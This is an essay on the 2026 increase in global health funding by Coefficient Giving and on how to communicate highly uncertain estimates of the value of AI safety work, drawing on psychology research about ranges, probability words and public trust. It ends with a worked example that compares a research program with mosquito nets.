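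### Coefficient Giving's billion dollars

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. This large increase in global health funding came just as many people were shortening their AI timelines. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives reasons that don't quite fit either a judgment that health is the better cause or a rush to spend before AI changes everything.

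The most important reason was that the organization expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from the foundation Good Ventures and other donors. When many donors are about to fund the same programs, a dollar saves more lives if it is spent before theirs. Spending now also helps charities hire staff and expand into new regions, so they can use the later money well.

Coefficient Giving calls the rapid progress of AI "a secondary factor." It expects that advanced AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that health donations would be needed less. A higher chance of such AI, or an earlier arrival, is therefore a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner, but it doesn't determine whether that budget should be larger or smaller than the budget for AI safety. The third factor was Good Ventures' long-standing preference for spending faster.

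AI may also have affected the decision indirectly. The expected money depends on what the statement calls "extremely volatile assets." Some observers think these are shares in AI companies, though the statement doesn't name them. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (September 2026) breaks the forecast into three uncertain parts: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that supports global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as it is to be low or zero.

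Coefficient Giving was also rapidly expanding its AI work when it made the grant, and has since described that expansion as urgent. A funder with several billion dollars can support both causes, so a donor with $10,000 can learn little from its choice about which is better.

The decision does change what that donor's money can buy. To spend more on health, Coefficient Giving halved its standard for grants. It used to look for programs that save a year of healthy life for about $50, and now accepts $100. GiveWell lowered its standard earlier in 2026, from eight times its benchmark to six, so the weakest program it now accepts costs a third more for the same benefit. By July, GiveWell had committed over $400 million for the year, nearly as much as in all of 2025 (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

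In July, Coefficient Giving described the $1 billion as a one-off surge. In November, it and Good Ventures promised a further $3.5 billion, an average of $1.75 billion a year for 2027 and 2028, so the surge has lasted longer than planned. If GiveWell has to lower its standard again to spend the money, AI safety work will need to remove slightly less risk per dollar to match the next health grant. Halving the standard would halve the required reduction, but estimates of how much risk a dollar removes differ by far more than a factor of two.

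## How to state such an estimate

Nearly all estimates of how much AI safety work lowers the risk rest on somebody's guess. Anyone who passes one on to donors has to decide how precise a number to give and how to convey that it may be badly wrong. Psychologists have tested some of the options on thousands of people, mostly with statistics far less uncertain than these estimates.

### A best guess and its resilience

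People often round a guess, or replace it with a phrase such as "fairly unlikely," to avoid sounding surer than they are. Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that they should give the exact guess and say how resilient it is, meaning how little they expect it to change with more thought or evidence. For example, someone whose best guess is 0.37 would give that number and add that an hour's thought might double or halve it.

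Resilience is separate from probability. A person may give a 50% chance that a coin lands heads and a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town they have never heard of. Spending a minute online would move the second estimate to almost 0% or 100% but wouldn't change the first.

Lewis describes two ways to express the uncertainty of an estimate. One is an error range, which works best when somebody will eventually learn the true value. The other is to say how far the estimate would probably move with more work. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of famine in South Sudan this year at 12% and expect five more hours of work to move that by 6 percentage points. This second way suits extinction better, since nobody ever learns the "right" probability of an event that happens once or never. The forecaster can also check the expected change by doing the five hours of work and seeing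 how far the estimate moves.

When people state how far their best guess might move, the movement has to be consistent with the guess. A best guess should equal the average of the guesses a person expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Otherwise, they already have a reason to change it. So someone at 0.37 who expects to end up at either 0.74 or 0.185 must think the lower figure twice as likely. The mismatch can be especially large with tiny probabilities. If a donor puts a project's chance of preventing extinction at one in ten million, but thinks more study is as likely to make that a thousand times higher as a thousand times lower, the average of those two results is about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the stated guess.

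Rounding errors also carry through a calculation. If the famine forecaster writes 10% instead of 12%, any product they calculate from it will be a sixth too low. Defenders of rounding reply that the last digit was noise anyway. In the forecasting studies that Lewis cites, sorting forecasts into seven bins made everyone's scores significantly worse, but rounding to the nearest 10% significantly hurt only the superforecasters. Lewis suspects that it hurts ordinary forecasters too, by an amount too small to detect. This is plausible because the studies used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, which small errors barely change. If the true chance is 12%, a forecast of 10% worsens the expected score by only 0.02², or 0.0004.

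In AI safety estimates, the difference between 10% and 12% hardly matters when other inputs differ by factors of thousands. But rounding to the nearest percent would reduce every donor's effect on the risk to zero. "About one in a million" keeps the order of magnitude, which is as much precision as most of these guesses can support. Following Lewis's advice to state the estimate's resilience matters far more than adding another digit.

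The main objection is that listeners take a precise figure as a sign of expertise. Someone who hears of a 12.4% chance of famine may assume that the speaker has studied the country, since people seldom give a hunch to a decimal place. He replied that listeners will fix on whatever number they hear, so it may as well be the one the speaker thinks most accurate. He also granted that a round number can be better for an audience that would take 12% as accurate to the nearest percent despite any warning. That probably describes most of the general public.

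### Ranges, sets and no number at all

A range such as "30% to 50%" can mean at least two things. The speaker may have a best guess and expect it to stay within the range after more thought. For example, someone with 60% confidence in a theory that implies 30%, and 40% confidence in one that implies 50%, has a best guess of 38%. Or the speaker may see no reason to prefer 38% to 35% or 45%, and so hold a set of probabilities without favoring any of them. In that case it is more honest to report the set, because picking one number would imply a judgment the speaker hasn't made. The listener needs to know which is meant, because two donations can always be ranked using a best guess but may not be rankable using a set.

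The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for analysts who advise decision-makers, recommends using ranges wherever possible, such as "between 1,200 and 1,800" instead of "1,500." But readers may assume that every value in a bare range is equally likely, which could badly mislead them about AI estimates. Suppose a charity says that its work lowers the risk by between one in a billion and one in 100,000. A reader who treats those values as equally likely gets an average of about one in 200,000. If the charity meant that each tenfold interval was equally likely, the average is about one in 900,000 and the median is one in ten million. Giving a best guess with the range, and saying whether it is a mean or a median, prevents this confusion.

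The guide also warns against ranges that leave out large known uncertainties, and suggests that analysts who can quantify very little may do better to give no number. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, setting out the steps by which AI could lead to catastrophe without estimating its probability. This suits their purpose, which is to find where safeguards could interrupt those steps. A donor deciding how to divide money can't avoid an estimate so easily, because any division implies some view of how likely the work is to help.

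Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defends publishing numbers even when they are weak. The paper's argument has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The first three are that by 2070 people will be able to build capable AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%), that they will have strong incentives to do so (80%), and that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40%). Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%.

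Carlsmith prefers numbers to a phrase like "significant risk" because they convey his best guesses and help people disagree productively. A reader who thinks the 40% should be 80% can see that this doubles the total to 10%. Two people who both say "significant risk" may never discover that one means 1% and the other 30%. Carlsmith also called the estimate "highly-unstable" and noted that most of the people he discusses it with already worry about AI. By May 2022, he had raised it to more than 10%, so it was unstable, as he had warned. He didn't examine what could lower the risk, so the figure is only a baseline.

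### How people read probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability words official meanings. "Very unlikely," for instance, means a chance below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these words as defined. In the study, 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability the writers had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of meanings, and others saw a numerical range beside each word. The table below combines the first two groups.

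| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median answer, no numbers in the sentence | Median answer, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three, the same as "unlikely." Even when shown the range, most readers chose a figure above 10%. The separate table of meanings helped only a little. A few sentences had confusing double negatives (it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent"), but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

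The result also holds outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words brought their answers closer to the official meanings. Budescu and other researchers also tried new cutoffs, based on how Americans use the phrases. About 40% of British and Australian readers' answers matched the new cutoffs, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. That is a clear improvement, but about 60% of answers still didn't match, so defined phrases are a poor way to tell donors about a risk.

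Organizations also define probability words differently. The US intelligence guidelines used in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%.

Words distort small probabilities most. Dhami and Mandel's *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* reviews evidence that people read words meant for chances below 10% as much larger chances. In one study it cites, people who read only words overestimated low chances of a drug's side effects, such as 2 in 100, compared with people who also saw the exact number. The paper also explains that words direct attention. "A small chance that AI kills everyone" makes people think of it happening, while "AI is unlikely to kill everyone" makes them think of it not happening, though a speaker could use either for a 3% risk.

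The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely," covers everything under 1%. A one-in-ten-million difference in probability is 100,000 times smaller than 1%, so no standard phrase describes it. Numbers are necessary but may not be enough, given how little the odds of a false fingerprint match affected jurors. Keeping the denominator the same may help, as the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit recommends for any comparison of fractions. For example, "100 in a million" is easier to compare with "1 in a million" than "1 in 10,000" is.

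### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many experts fear that people will stop believing them if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

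The next table gives effect sizes pooled from four experiments. An effect size is the difference between a group's average and the average of people who saw no uncertainty, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| What people judged | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
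| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A range made people see the number as less certain but hardly changed their trust in its source. A vague admission of uncertainty reduced trust more, perhaps because readers had to imagine how wrong the number might be. Adding the word "estimated" had almost no effect, even on how uncertain people thought the number was.

In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website rated its unemployment figure. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the 3.9% rate thought the figure slightly less certain (an effect of 0.19) but trusted it no less.

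*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison during the Covid-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and didn't affect trust in its source. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found similarly small effects for projections of future deaths. In both studies, a warning of uncertainty without numbers could lower trust in the estimate and in its source.

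Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment with a different result, in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw one number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes research on environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. So trust can rise in some people and fall in others even when the average effect is near zero.

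### What carries over to AI risk

The findings about probability words probably carry over best to AI risk. They held in every language tested, and in the Illinois study people's views on climate change didn't explain how they read the phrases. Someone who tells the public that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" should expect many people to understand a probability several times higher than intended.

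The findings about trust are harder to apply. The closest match is van der Bles and colleagues' fourth experiment, on migration from the European Union to Britain, a subject that divides the public. People who disliked immigration trusted the official figure less, but the way the text expressed uncertainty affected them no differently than others. Giving a range of 68,000 to 132,000 around the estimate of 101,000 didn't significantly lower trust, but a vague warning did (effect size 0.42).

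But civil servants had produced that figure from data, and the top of the range was only twice the bottom. An AI safety charity may have to give a range whose top is a thousand times the bottom, based on the judgment of people who want the donation. None of the experiments here tested a range like that. In one of them, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was, possibly because they had no way to tell a wide range from a narrow one. A thousandfold range would probably lower trust in the number more, and it should, since the number deserves less trust. Encouragingly, people can rely less on a number without thinking worse of whoever was open about its uncertainty.

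These studies also measured only what people said about a number, so they can't show whether a fuller statement from a charity would lead donors to choose better.

### Where a number comes from, and how large it is

Skeptics and advocates of AI safety work misunderstand each other partly because they confuse the baseline risk with the difference the work would make. But many skeptics who call the case a Pascal's mugging would object even if that difference were large. They object that Pascal's reasoning asks people to change their lives, or a government to change its laws, because of an argument with no record of observations behind it. Defending the size of the estimate, or naming famous scientists who agree with it, doesn't address this objection.

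Suppose a hospital's records show that 5% of patients die after a certain operation, and a surgeon guesses that 5% will die after a new one. Both figures may be the best available, but an outsider can easily check only the first, and the second will probably change a lot after the first hundred patients. A skeptic is right to treat them differently, but would be wrong to conclude that the new operation is safe because nobody has data on it. People make this mistake about AI when they reject a 5% estimate as unscientific and then act as if the risk were zero.

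The skeptic's objection can also change the calculation, because under Karnofsky's adjustment for error, a guess of 5% should move a donor less than a measured 5%. An advocate can therefore answer the objection by saying which inputs were measured, which come from similar cases and which are guesses. For AI safety, the weakest guess is usually the share of the risk that the research removes. If the two sides agree on that, they can debate the size of that share rather than the comparison to Pascal.

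### What a complete statement contains

A listener who hears "AI safety does a thousand times more good than bednets" can't tell whether the speaker expects a large effect on people now alive or a tiny effect on trillions who don't yet exist, even though the claim sounds like a measurement. The table lists what the listener would need to know, and why.

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
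|---|---|
| The kind of catastrophe, and the period | People compare extinction this century with a lesser disaster in the next five years |
| The baseline risk and the difference made | A donor takes a 5% risk for a 5% chance of preventing it |
| The sum of money, and what it would buy elsewhere | Nobody can calculate a cost per life |
| Whose lives count | The same project can be worse than nets or a thousand times better |
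| The mean and the median | A few extreme possibilities supply most of the value, and nobody notices |
| The chances of no effect and of harm | Donors who dislike those outcomes can't apply their own attitude to risk |
| The source and resilience of each input | A guess looks like data |
| The assumption that would reverse the conclusion | A donor who rejects that assumption follows the advice anyway |

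Sienicki and Sienicki's categories are useful for specifying the kind of catastrophe: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future, in which people might live on in comfort. A figure for all three together will be higher than a figure for extinction alone. The period also matters, just as a 10% chance of rain means little without a place and time.

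Few people will read eight caveats. The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit recommends starting with the two or three that affect the result most and explaining what each means for the decision. In most comparisons between AI safety and bed nets, those would be whose lives count and how little anyone knows about the effect of AI safety work.

### The claim rewritten

Suppose a charity wants $10 million for a research program and believes the thousandfold claim. All the inputs here are invented:

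- The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 5%.
- The program has a 90% chance of not affecting that risk, a 7% chance of lowering it and a 3% chance of raising it.
- If it has an effect, it removes or adds 0.01% of the baseline risk on average.
- The difference made is therefore (7% − 3%) × 0.01% × 5%, or one in 5 million.

With 8 billion people at stake, the program saves 1,600 lives in expectation. Spending $10 million on nets at $5,500 per life saves about 1,800. The thousandfold claim holds only if about 9 trillion people are at stake, in which case the program saves 1.8 million lives in expectation. Nine trillion people is 10 billion lives per century for 90,000 years.

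For specialists, the charity could write:

> If 9 trillion possible future people count as much as people now alive, spending $10 million on this program saves about 1,000 times as many lives in expectation as spending it on mosquito nets at $5,500 per life. If only people now alive count, the program saves about 1,600 lives in expectation and nets save 1,800. We put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%, based on our reading of expert surveys. The other inputs are our guesses. We see a 90% chance that the program leaves the risk unchanged, 7% that it lowers it and 3% that it raises it. If the risk changes, the mean size of the change is 0.01% of the baseline risk and the median is 0.002%. If we use the median instead of the mean and count future people, the program saves about 200 times as many lives as nets. Another month of study would probably change our estimate of the mean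 by a factor of three, more often down than up. Nets are the better choice if the program is as likely to do harm as good, or if AI that could kill everyone arrives before the work ends in 2030.

For the public, it could write:

> Giving $10 million to this research would most likely change nothing, and it could do harm. Our best guess is that it would lower the chance of AI killing everyone this century from 500,000 in 10 million to 499,998 in 10 million. If we count only people alive today, mosquito nets would do slightly more good. The research would do about a thousand times more good than the nets only if we also count trillions of people who might live over the next 90,000 years. Nobody has measured how well this kind of research works, so our guess could be far too high or too low.

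The public version leaves out the medians and how much the guess is expected to change, because most readers couldn't use them. It mentions the factor of a thousand only in the sentence that states the condition it depends on, because people who repeat an estimate tend to keep the number and drop the caveats. Before publishing, the charity could show the text to a few dozen people and ask whether they think the donation will probably prevent a catastrophe. If many say yes, the wording is misleading even if it is accurate.

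A charity that can't defend even a guess about the program's effect can state the break-even value instead. Counting only people now alive, $10 million of research would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 4.4 million to save as many lives in expectation as the same amount spent on nets. An advocate would then have to explain how the program could achieve that much, and a skeptic could say which step seems unlikely.
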